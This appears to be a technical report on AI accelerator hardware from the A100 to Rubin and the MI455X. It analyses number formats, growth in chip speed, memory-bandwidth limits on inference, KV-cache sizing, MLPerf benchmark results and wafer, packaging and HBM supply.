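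By this count, halving the bits lets a chip fit four times as many multipliers, but the speed usually only doubles. The registers deliver a fixed number of bits per clock cycle to each Tensor Core, so numbers half as long arrive only twice as fast. The adders also shrink much less than the multipliers, because sums need more precision than their inputs. The H100, for example, adds its FP8 products in FP16 or FP32.

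Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared the specified speeds of existing chips in different number formats. Compared with FP32 on the same GPU, Tensor Cores were on average about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in FP16 and 13 times in INT8. For the H100 the gains were about 7, 15 and 30 times. Going from 32 bits to 8 should give only a factor of four. The rest comes from dedicated matrix hardware, which needs fewer instructions and less data movement for each operation.

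Doubling the speed when the number format's bit width halves is also a design choice, and NVIDIA has started to depart from it. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter formats can continue. A 2-bit number could take only four values.

### Training in FP8 and FP4

A faster number format is useful only if the model still learns and answers well. Accuracy is easier to keep when running a finished model than when training one, because the weights no longer change and developers can check the rounded version against the original. NVIDIA says that NVFP4 usually comes within about 1 percent of FP8 accuracy, but that claim applies only to running models.

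Training adds many tiny corrections to the weights, and a short format would round most of them away. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in a longer format and use the short one only for the large matrix multiplications. They may also leave sensitive parts of the model in 16 bits. The H100's hardware and software can choose between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic for each layer. A training run described as FP8 therefore does only part of its work at the FP8 speed.

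There is good evidence that FP8 works for full-scale training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the computation in training its V3 model, released in December 2024. Its technical report put the difference in training loss (the model's prediction error) between FP8 and BF16 at under 0.25 percent. V3 was among the strongest open models of its time.

FP4 training has a much shorter record. In a 2025 paper on pretraining with NVFP4, NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in FP8. The researchers kept some layers in higher precision and randomly rounded the gradients (the values used to correct each weight) up or down so that rounding errors would tend to cancel out.

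This is a strong result for a model of that size, but the largest models have at least a hundred times as many parameters. NVIDIA also has an interest in FP4, the format in which its new chips gain the most. It is still unclear how much of a frontier training run can use FP4 without extra training to make up for lost accuracy.

### Rubin and the MI355X

Rubin's gain over Blackwell depends on the number format. In FP8 and FP4, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GPU in a GB200, but in BF16 it is only 1.6 times as fast. A developer who trains in BF16 therefore gets less than half of the advertised improvement.

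The block counts suggest why. NVIDIA gives Rubin 224 blocks, 1.4 times Blackwell's 160, and says that its Tensor Cores do twice as much per tick. Multiplying these gives 2.8, and a clock about 25 percent faster would make up the rest of the 3.5. In BF16, the extra blocks and a modest increase in clock speed are enough to explain the whole gain, so NVIDIA seems to have doubled the width only for the shorter formats. (If the GB200 has some of its 160 blocks switched off, the blocks contributed a little more and the clock a little less.)

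Rubin's sparse rating of 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 depends on compressing intermediate results. NVIDIA describes how this works in attention, the step in which a language model decides how much each earlier token matters for the current one:

1. The Tensor Cores multiply two matrices in full to produce a score for each pair of tokens.
2. Rubin stores the scores in a compressed form, with room for two values out of every four and a record of their positions.
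3. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into proportions.
4. The Tensor Cores multiply these proportions by a third matrix, skipping the values that the compression left out.

The last two steps then handle about half as much data. The compression suits attention because most earlier tokens matter very little for any one new token, so their scores are close to zero. If three or four neighbouring scores all mattered, the compression would presumably lose some information. NVIDIA says the method preserves accuracy, but the dense 35 petaFLOP/s is the safer figure for comparing Rubin with other chips.

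AMD's MI355X has fewer arithmetic blocks than its predecessor. The MI300X has a commonly quoted 304 compute units running at 2.1 GHz, and the MI355X has 256 at 2.4 GHz. AMD doubled the FP8 throughput of each unit, so the total still rose from 2.6 to 5 petaFLOP/s:

0.84 (units) × 2 (work per unit) × 1.14 (clock) ≈ 1.9.

The transistor count rose only 1.2-fold, so FP8 speed per transistor rose about 1.6-fold. AMD also added FP4, at 10 petaFLOP/s. The chip's speeds in all three short formats are very close to those of the GB200's GPU: 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 5 in FP8 and 10 in FP4. The MI455X then quadrupled the FP4 speed to 40 petaFLOP/s with 1.7 times as many transistors.

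### How fast speed per chip has grown

Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a range of 2.1 to 2.6. It counted gains from Tensor Cores and shorter formats separately, and found that FP16 on Tensor Cores added roughly a further tenfold. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found the same rate for 16-bit arithmetic, or 36 percent a year, and also treated Tensor Cores and special formats as an additional gain.

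The dataset has since grown to more than 180 accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, and was last updated on November 19, 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated the same month, tracks chip performance per dollar but gives no new growth rate for speed per chip.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster growth. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. Dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years. For the best GPU of each year, FP16 speed doubled every 1.32 years.

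The two groups disagree mainly about what to count. Del Sozzo and colleagues use Tensor Core speed for every GPU that has Tensor Cores, arguing that these do the same arithmetic as the ordinary units. They also leave out other companies' chips and consumer cards, which they consider too rarely used for AI to deserve much weight. Their figure better matches the gains in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. It predicts a sevenfold gain over four years, close to the 7.2-fold gain from the A100 to the B200, whereas a doubling every 2.3 years predicts only 3.3-fold.

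The faster rate is less reliable for forecasting because it includes improvements that NVIDIA could make only once. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the FP32 speed for those years. Their FP16 curve therefore jumps when NVIDIA added FP16 and again when it added Tensor Cores in 2017, which together raised the speed about tenfold. They make a similar criticism of "Huang's law", a popular claim about GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive. It mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, which they estimate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

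The most recent step, from Blackwell in 2024 to Rubin in 2026, fits the slower rate better. BF16 speed rose 1.6- to 1.8-fold, a rate that doubles speed every 2.4 to 2.9 years. FP4 speed rose at least 3.5-fold, doubling in little over a year.

### The forecast of a plateau

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that GPU speed would plateau between 2027 and 2035 at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s. The forecast covers FP32 speed without Tensor Cores.

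Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted their model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress. The model extends both trends to their limits. Transistors stop shrinking at a size most likely below 3 nm and no smaller than 0.7 nm, with a median date of 2030. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until cores become too small to work well. The median date for that is 2033, after which the predicted speed is flat.

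The forecast leaves out Tensor Cores, so it should be compared with the FP32 speeds of the ordinary units, which are 67 teraFLOP/s for the H100, 80 for Blackwell and 130 for Rubin. Rubin's TF32 speed of 2,000 teraFLOP/s, twice the forecast's upper limit, comes from Tensor Cores.

The forecast has held so far, but its main test is still to come, as Rubin has only just passed the bottom of the predicted range. From the A100 to Rubin, FP32 speed rose 6.7-fold in six years, doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate, a GPU would reach the top of the range in about 2032 or 2033, close to the median date for the final limit.

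However, the growth has had different causes from those in the model. Blackwell's 80 teraFLOP/s comes from two dies, so each die does 40, well below the H100's 67. The model has no separate variable for die area, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu say it does not allow for three-dimensional designs, such as AMD's stacked dies. The model also uses process node names as a measure of transistor size, although the names are now only labels.

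The model's assumption that designers would use fewer transistors per core over time has held up less well. Transistors per CUDA Core rose from 4.3 million in NVIDIA's H100 to about 10 million in Blackwell, because NVIDIA was using transistors for Tensor Cores and the rest of the chip rather than for more CUDA Cores. FP32 speed could therefore level off early because AI developers have little use for it, while FP4 speed keeps rising.

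A physical limit on transistors would still affect the short formats. BF16 speed per transistor has been flat since 2022, and the gains in FP8 and FP4 came from redesigning the Tensor Cores around fewer bits. If transistors stop shrinking and formats shorter than FP4 prove unusable, chip designers will have to get most further speed from larger packages, faster clocks or more specialised circuits.

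## What the memory figures mean for running models

Running a trained model is called inference, and a language model does it in two phases. It processes the whole prompt during prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time during decode. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

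A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 occupies 70 GB. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, so a 30,000-token prompt needs about 4.2 quadrillion. Attention adds about 1.2 quadrillion if the model has the same layout as Meta's Llama 3 70B. A B200 working at its FP8 peak would finish in 1.2 seconds. Reading the weights from memory takes only 9 milliseconds, because the chip can use each weight for thousands of tokens before it fetches the next.

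When a B200 serves one user, it cannot reuse one read of the weights for several tokens during decode. The model must choose each token before starting on the next, and the caches cannot hold 70 GB of weights, so the chip reads them all from memory again for every token. Each read takes 9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the Tensor Cores would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

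### The ceiling on generation speed

The reading time sets an upper limit on decode:

generation steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

For the 70 GB model on one H100, this gives 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 steps per second. The table repeats the calculation for the other chips except the first A100, whose 40 GB of memory cannot hold the model.

| Accelerator | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling (steps per second) |
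|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB | 2.0 | 29 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200, B300, MI355X | 8 | 114 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 274 |
| MI455X | 23.3 | 333 |

The formula does not include peak arithmetic speed, so a single user would see no difference between the B200 and the B300, although the B300 does 50 percent more FP4 operations per second. Storing the weights in FP4 would nearly double every figure in the table, since the chip would read about half as many bytes. AMD's MI455X can keep weights in memory in 4 bits and convert them to 6 or 8 bits for the arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome.

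Real chips fall short of the ceiling because they do not reach their peak bandwidth. AMD said the 20 TB/s measured on the MI455X during decode was 3.8 times the MI355X's performance. If that figure compares bandwidth, the MI355X reached only about 5.3 of its 8 TB/s, so the newer chip gained from better use of its memory as well as from faster memory. NVIDIA describes decode as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" and puts more weight on how efficiently programs use the memory than on its peak rating.

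Software can also produce more than one token per step. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, reading its weights from memory only once, as it would to produce a single token. If three out of four guesses are right, that one pass can yield several tokens. The memory-bandwidth ceiling limits the large model's steps per second, so tokens per second can exceed it.

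### The KV cache

The model would waste a lot of arithmetic if it processed the whole conversation again for each new token. Instead it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer: a key, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. This store is the KV cache. Its size is

2 × heads × numbers per head × layers × tokens × users × bytes per number,

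where the 2 stands for keys and values and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step. Llama 3 70B has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers in each of its 80 layers, which makes 163,840 numbers per token, or 0.16 MB at one byte each.

The cache is small for a short chat but large for an AI agent, whose context includes everything it has read and done so far. In 230 coding and office-workflow sessions that NVIDIA (2026) plotted from a new benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that growth would increase the cache for one session from 4.9 GB to 33 GB.

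The next table shows how many of these sessions fit on one chip alongside the 70 GB of weights. It uses advertised capacities, so a B200 in a server that offers 180 GB per chip would hold slightly fewer.

| Accelerator | Memory left after weights (GB) | Sessions of 30,000 tokens | Sessions of 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB, H100 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| H200 | 71 | 14 | 2 |
| B200 | 122 | 24 | 3 |
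| B300, Rubin, MI355X | 218 | 44 | 6 |
| MI455X | 362 | 73 | 11 |

From the H100 to the B200, total memory rose 2.4-fold but the memory left for users rose 12-fold.

The cache also lowers the maximum speed, because each step reads every user's cache. A B200 with one 200,000-token session reads 103 GB per step and can do at most 78 steps per second instead of 114. With 24 sessions of 30,000 tokens, it reads 188 GB per step and can do at most about 43 steps per second, or about 43 tokens per second for each user and 1,020 in total.

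If a chip fills its memory and reads all of it at every step, the most steps it can run per second is its memory bandwidth divided by its capacity. This limit is 42 steps per second for the H100 and the B200, 28 for the B300 and 67 for Rubin. The B300 can hold the caches of many more users than the B200, but if it reads all of them at every step, each user gets slower answers.

*Inference economics of language models* (Ege Erdil, Epoch AI, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to argue that memory capacity rarely limits efficient serving on NVIDIA chips. Reading all 80 GB of an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds, so a service that must generate each token in less time cannot use the full capacity. The argument is weaker for agents, because an agent waiting for a program to finish needs no memory bandwidth but its cache still takes up space. If the server deletes a 200,000-token cache, a Rubin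 GPU needs at least 4.6 seconds at its FP8 peak to rebuild it.

Servers can also move idle caches to the CPU's cheaper memory. NVIDIA's Vera CPU, which it pairs with Rubin, has up to 1.5 TB of memory, and programs can treat that memory and the GPU's HBM as one pool. The link between the CPU and GPU runs at 1.8 TB/s. If that figure counts both directions, a 33 GB cache could return to the GPU in about 40 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the time it would take to rebuild.

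### Batching and mixture-of-experts models

Servers make up for the idle arithmetic by batching, which means writing one token for each of many users in the same step. The chip still reads the weights only once, so extra users cost almost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Ignoring the KV cache, Erdil puts that point at

break-even batch = bytes per number × peak speed ÷ (2 × bandwidth).

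A B200 in FP8 reaches its maximum total output at about 281 users (1 × 4,500 ÷ (2 × 8)). Each of them could receive 114 tokens per second, for a total of 32,000. With more users, everyone's answers slow down and the total stays the same.

Long contexts make such a batch impossible on one chip, because the caches of 281 users with 30,000 tokens each would take up about 1,380 GB, seven times the B200's memory. Only 24 such users fit, and with that many the chip does arithmetic at about 5 percent of its peak rate. Erdil's break-even batch is therefore a poor guide for agents, though it is a good one for short chats.

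Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so it needs about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic as a conventional model of its size. It needs just as much memory capacity, though, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

The saving in bandwidth depends on the batch. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each expert layer and picks 8 for each token, or one in 32. If every token picks at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a step has to read is

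1 − (1 − 1/32)^(number of users).

One user needs 3 percent of the experts, 8 users need 22 percent, 32 users need 64 percent and 100 users need 96 percent. A large batch therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step, but many users share those reads. These percentages are approximate because expert selection in real models is not random.

DeepSeek also shrank the KV cache. Its multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per token and layer instead of full keys and values. With 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 stores about 31,000 numbers per token, a fifth of what the 70-billion-parameter model stores, even though it is almost ten times as large. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic that attention requires. Erdil concludes that decode in models of this type, unlike in most, tends to be limited by arithmetic rather than memory at long contexts. These models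 include some of the most widely used open ones.

### Holding a trillion parameters

A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB in FP4, more than any single accelerator sold so far can hold. NVIDIA's version, with its shared scale factors, needs about 562 GB. The table gives the number of chips needed to hold the weights alone. The last column also uses the memory that servers actually offer, where that is known.

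| Accelerator | Advertised capacity (GB) | Chips for 500 GB | Chips for 562 GB of usable memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB | 40 | 13 | 15 |
| A100 80 GB, H100 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| H200 | 141 | 4 | 4 |
| B200 | 192 | 3 | 4 |
| B300 | 288 | 2 | 3 |
| Rubin, MI355X | 288 | 2 | 2 |
| MI455X | 432 | 2 | 2 |

Rounding up to whole GPUs hides some differences in spare memory. Two Rubin GPUs holding 500 GB of weights have 76 GB left for users, while two MI455Xs have 364 GB.

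These minimums are also too small for good service. Three B200s can read a 500 GB model 48 times a second, so if the model uses all its weights at every step, each user gets at most 48 tokens per second. With 72 B200s, each chip holds only 7 GB of the model and reads it in less than a millisecond. Operators use the extra chips for their bandwidth as well as their capacity.

### Seventy-two GPUs as one memory

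NVIDIA connected at most eight H100s in a standard server through NVLink, and with Blackwell it extended the link to a rack of 72 GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 GB of HBM, while a GB200 rack has about 13.4 TB of usable HBM and a GB300 rack about 20 TB. Rubin's rack has 20.7 TB, and AMD's Helios has 31 TB across its 72 MI455Xs. The weights of a trillion-parameter model in FP4 take up under 4 percent of a GB200 rack's memory. The rest can hold the KV caches for nearly 400 sessions of 200,000 tokens, even if each cache is as large as the 70-billion-parameter model's.

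Models are also growing faster than the memory on a single accelerator. At a conference in August 2026, AMD said the largest models had grown from about a trillion parameters in 2023 to more than 10 trillion in 2026, a tenfold rise in three years. NVIDIA's memory per accelerator rose 7.2-fold in six years. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs at least 18 Rubin GPUs, a quarter of a rack, just to hold its weights.

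The memory in a rack works only partly as a single pool, because a Blackwell GPU reads its own HBM at 8 TB/s but exchanges data with other GPUs over NVLink at 0.9 TB/s in each direction, about a ninth as fast. Software therefore leaves the weights in place. Each GPU multiplies by its own share of a matrix and sends the much smaller results to the others. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software sends tokens to the GPUs that hold the experts they need.

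Communication is much slower outside the linked group. Erdil gives 450 GB/s in each direction between H100s in the same server and 50 GB/s between servers. Delay also matters because GPUs combine partial results several times in every layer. In Erdil's approximation of NVIDIA's communication software, each extra GPU in a server adds 1.2 microseconds to each of these exchanges, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds.

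These delays limit how far a provider can speed up answers by adding GPUs. Erdil's simple model of decode has two parts. Reading time shrinks as more GPUs share the weights, and waiting time grows because more GPUs have to exchange results:

time per token ≈ layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√GPUs − 1) + model size ÷ (GPUs × bandwidth)

The best estimated result for Llama 3 70B in 16 bits on H100s is 234 tokens per second, using 26 GPUs. In each step, the GPUs spend about 1.6 milliseconds reading memory and 2.6 milliseconds waiting for one another. Larger models do best on more GPUs, such as 79 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. A linked group of eight GPUs is too small for any of these cases, but 72 is enough for most. The estimates are rough because they ignore long contexts and assume the lowest possible delay.

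In Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil concludes that at scale the delay between GPUs limits speed more than memory bandwidth does, and that the time per token changes only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's bandwidth, so by that rule it would raise the fastest possible speed only about 1.8-fold if the delays stayed the same. Providers who use fewer GPUs for the same speed would get the full 5.7-fold gain in the single-chip ceiling.

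Ma and Patterson agree that network latency now matters more than bandwidth, because decode sends many small messages. NVIDIA has worked on this in its Rubin GPUs, which can count incoming data to detect when a transfer is complete, whereas Blackwell GPUs have to check and update a separate flag, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

### The memory wall

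Computer scientists have worried since the 1990s that processor speeds would outpace memory speeds. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the problem for AI. It reports that over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and bandwidth between chips 30-fold, or 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4 times every two years.

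Gholami and colleagues also timed three older language models on an Intel processor. GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once. The two do about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 needs far more memory reads for each one. The test used a batch of one, and they note that results may differ for large batches and long prompts.

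The memory-to-compute ratio, which is bandwidth divided by peak speed, is a more direct test for accelerators. The table gives it in bytes per thousand operations, and the last two columns give Erdil's break-even batch size for each format.

| Accelerator | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Break-even batch, BF16 | Break-even batch, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB | 5.0 | – | – | 201 | – |
| A100 80 GB | 6.5 | – | – | 153 | – |
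| H100 | 3.4 | 1.7 | – | 296 | 296 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 2.4 | – | 206 | 206 |
| B200 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 281 | 281 |
| B300 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 281 | 281 |
| Rubin | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 208 | 456 |

In BF16, the ratio of memory bandwidth to compute speed almost halved from the 80 GB A100 to the H100, stayed about the same in the B200 and rose by a third in Rubin. In FP8, it fell by almost 40 percent from the B200 to Rubin, because FP8 speed rose much faster than bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is therefore less likely to limit Rubin than the B200 in BF16, but more likely to limit it in FP8.

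The choice of number format has an even larger effect over six years. From the first A100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 12.3-fold and BF16 speed rose 12.8-fold, so speed barely outgrew bandwidth. Speed rose 112-fold if BF16 on the A100 is compared with FP4 on Rubin. But an FP4 number takes up a quarter of the space, so Rubin's memory can deliver 49 times as many FP4 numbers per second as the A100's could deliver BF16 numbers. The gap between calculation speed and the rate at which memory supplies numbers therefore widened 2.3-fold. At the growth rates Gholami and colleagues measured, it would have widened 6.6-fold.

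Ma and Patterson base their argument on 64-bit speed, which rose 80-fold on NVIDIA's GPUs from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. But 64-bit is the wrong format for that prediction. NVIDIA has hardly raised 64-bit speed since the H100, and Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's bandwidth, so the gap in that format has shrunk a lot since 2022. The prediction holds for Rubin when speed is measured in FP8 or FP4.

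Memory bandwidth would still limit decode even if the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth shrank. An accelerator serving agents with long contexts may use only a few percent of its arithmetic capacity, so it would still benefit from more bandwidth. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from broader evidence that memory limits the speed of language models more than arithmetic does.

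Ma and Patterson propose storing weights, which do not change during inference, in stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of HBM. The KV cache would have to stay in HBM, because flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to start a read. They also suggest placing arithmetic circuits directly on or under the memory. Such a chip would need only modest peak speed, since decode does little arithmetic per byte.

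### What the benchmarks measured

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons. Its inference tests measure how many tokens per second a system produces, either offline, with all requests available at the start, or as a server with limits on response time. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. The next table compares the MLPerf gains per GPU with the gains in bandwidth and peak speed. The peak column accounts for any difference in number format between the two chips.

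| Newer chip against older | Task | GPUs | Gain per GPU | Gain in bandwidth | Gain in peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, H100 | Running Llama 2 70B | 1 | about 4 | 2.4 | 4.5 (FP4 against FP8) |
| B200, H100 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 (BF16) |
| GB300, GB200 | Running DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | up to 1.45 | 1.0 | 1.5 (FP4) |
| Rubin, GB300 | Running DeepSeek-R1 | 72 and 288 | 1.75 | 2.4 | 2.3 (FP4) |
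| Rubin, GB300 | Training DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 (BF16), 3.5 (FP8) |
| Rubin, GB300 | Training six other models | 64 to 128 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 (BF16), 3.5 (FP8) |
| MI355X, MI350X | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 8 | about 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The first two rows come from results that NVIDIA published in 2024. The fourfold gain on Llama 2 70B could be due to faster arithmetic or to higher effective memory bandwidth. The B200 ran the model in FP4 and the H100 in FP8, so the B200's weights were half the size and its memory could deliver twice as many for the same bandwidth. This made the effective gain in bandwidth 4.8-fold. In training tests the same year, NVIDIA trained a GPT-3-sized model on 64 Blackwell GPUs, while Hopper, the H100's generation, had needed 256 to reach its best speed per GPU. NVIDIA attributed the difference to Blackwell's larger and faster memory.

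The GB300 is a cleaner test because it has the same bandwidth as the GB200. NVIDIA measured up to 45 percent more throughput per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. That is close to the 50 percent gain in FP4 speed, although the extra memory capacity and faster attention hardware may have helped. The result is also consistent with Erdil's point that DeepSeek's compressed cache shifts the limit towards arithmetic.

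NVIDIA also reports that the GB300 is 4.7 times as fast per GPU as Hopper on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test, at 5,842 tokens per second against 1,253, and 5.2 times as fast in the server test. MLCommons did not verify the Hopper figures. Eight H100s cannot hold the model in FP8, so the Hopper system probably used H200s. If so, memory bandwidth rose only 1.7-fold, and most of the gain came from FP4, faster arithmetic and the larger group of linked GPUs.

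Rubin's inference results are harder to interpret. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput, and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports 2.5 to 3.7 times. The lower figure matches the gains in both bandwidth and dense FP4 speed, which are almost the same. Rubin also draws about 1.6 times as much power, so its throughput per watt is only 1.5 to 2.3 times the GB300's.

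The gap is smaller on DeepSeek-R1, partly because software for the older chip has improved. NVIDIA lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s, or about 16,400 and 9,400 per GPU. The GB300 reached 5,842 tokens per second per GPU offline in its first round in 2025 and about 8,700 in April 2026. If the newest figures are also for the offline test, Rubin is 2.8 times as fast as the GB300 was at its debut but only 1.75 times as fast as the GB300 is now. Rubin's software is new and will probably improve too.

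Training gains were mostly smaller. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 across the seven tasks in MLPerf Training v6.1. Six of the seven gains were no larger than the 1.6-fold rise in BF16 speed, and well below the rises in bandwidth and FP8 speed. Training does much more arithmetic per byte than decode, so these gains are roughly in line with the hardware ratios if much of the work still runs in 16 bits.

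The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, which 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained to the target in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s. The cloud company CoreWeave found a similar pattern when it compared Rubin with the GB200, with a 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek-V3 using 256 GPUs and a 1.9-fold gain on the small Llama 3.1 8B using 72. DeepSeek designed V3 to train mainly in FP8, where Rubin improved most, and V3 also benefits more from faster links because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Either could explain its larger gain, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

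AMD's MI355X and MI350X have the same memory, so comparing them is another test with bandwidth held constant. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* found the MI355X about 20 percent faster at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. That is about twice the gap in peak clock, probably because the MI355X has a higher power limit. Hardwareluxx warns that such results don't compare chips alone, because servers, networks and software also differ. In this round, software alone made NVIDIA's existing hardware 20 to 85 percent faster, depending on the model, which is as large as many of the gains from a new generation of chips.

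The largest gain is on MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that tests agents with long contexts. NVIDIA compared systems running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. In total, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second and 48 GB300s produced 2,210, which is a 28-fold gain per GPU and an 11-fold gain per kilowatt. The Rubin result is provisional until MLCommons has reviewed it.

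No part of the hardware improved by close to 28 times. The minimum speed probably accounts for much of the difference. The GB300 system met it with 48 simultaneous requests, one per GPU, so it got almost no benefit from batching. The Rubin system met it with 1,024, or 32 per GPU. A chip that is only a few times faster can serve many times more users if the older chip barely meets the speed requirement. When NVIDIA compared the two systems on three models with the same number of simultaneous requests, each Rubin user received tokens 3 to 5 times as fast, which is much closer to the gains in bandwidth and arithmetic.

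## Wafers, packaging and memory supply

Adding dies and memory to each accelerator also reduces the number that the same factories can make. Each one needs advanced processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, which few companies can supply, and whichever runs out first limits output. TSMC makes most of the world's supply of these wafers and nearly all the CoWoS packaging, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

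### From a wafer to a finished accelerator

Epoch AI uses three formulas to work out how much of each input a given number of accelerators needs:

logic wafers = units ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = units × GB per unit × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

A set is the dies one accelerator needs, so a B200 set is two dies. Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that pass testing. It appears in all three formulas because the dies and memory in a failed package are lost.

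A 300 mm wafer holds about 62 H100 dies, excluding 3 mm at the edge as Epoch AI does. At a die yield of 60 percent, the value Epoch AI considers most likely for the similar B200 die, 37 are good. TSMC then mounts each good die on an interposer with its memory. An H100 die and its six stack sites need a rectangle of roughly 50 by 35 mm, and about 28 of those fit on a CoWoS wafer, so the 37 dies need 1.3 CoWoS wafers and about 3,000 GB of HBM. Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-S, the older process, at 95 to 99 percent. At 97 percent, the 37 dies become 36 working H100s.

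A wafer of B200 dies also yields about 37 good dies, but each B200 uses two, so they make only 18 or 19 pairs. Each pair needs an interposer of roughly 57 by 54 mm, and 16 interposers fit on a CoWoS wafer. Packaging all the pairs takes 1.2 CoWoS wafers and about 3,600 GB of HBM. Packaging yield is the most uncertain number. Epoch AI's cost model of the B200 uses a range of 65 to 95 percent, and at 80 percent the wafer of dies produces 15 working B200s.

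The next table scales these figures to a million accelerators. The interposer sizes come from rough layouts of the parts, so the CoWoS figures could be off by 10 percent or more. The supply column adds up Epoch AI's quarterly wafer estimates for 2025 and converts its $35 billion figure for the HBM market into GB at $15 per GB.

| Input | One million H100s | One million B200s | World supply in 2025 | B200s' share of supply |
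|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 28,000 | 67,000 | 3.8 million | 2% |
| CoWoS wafers | 37,000 | 78,000 | about 645,000 | 12% |
| HBM (million GB) | 82 | 240 | about 2,300 | 10% |

A B200 needs between 2.1 and 2.9 times as much of each input as an H100 and is 2.3 times as fast in BF16. A logic wafer therefore provides about 36 petaFLOP/s of BF16 speed when made into H100s and about 34 when made into B200s. The B200's silicon is denser, but its lower packaging yield outweighs that gain. At 95 percent packaging yield, a wafer made into B200s would provide about 40 petaFLOP/s.

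If all of the 2025 supply had gone into B200s, at 80 percent packaging yield, CoWoS capacity would have been enough for 8.2 million accelerators, HBM for 9.7 million and logic wafers for 57 million. The B300 has the same dies and the same number of stacks, so CoWoS capacity would also have been enough for 8.2 million B300s. But each B300 has more memory, 288 GB, so HBM would have been enough for only 6.5 million, and the limit would have been memory instead of packaging.

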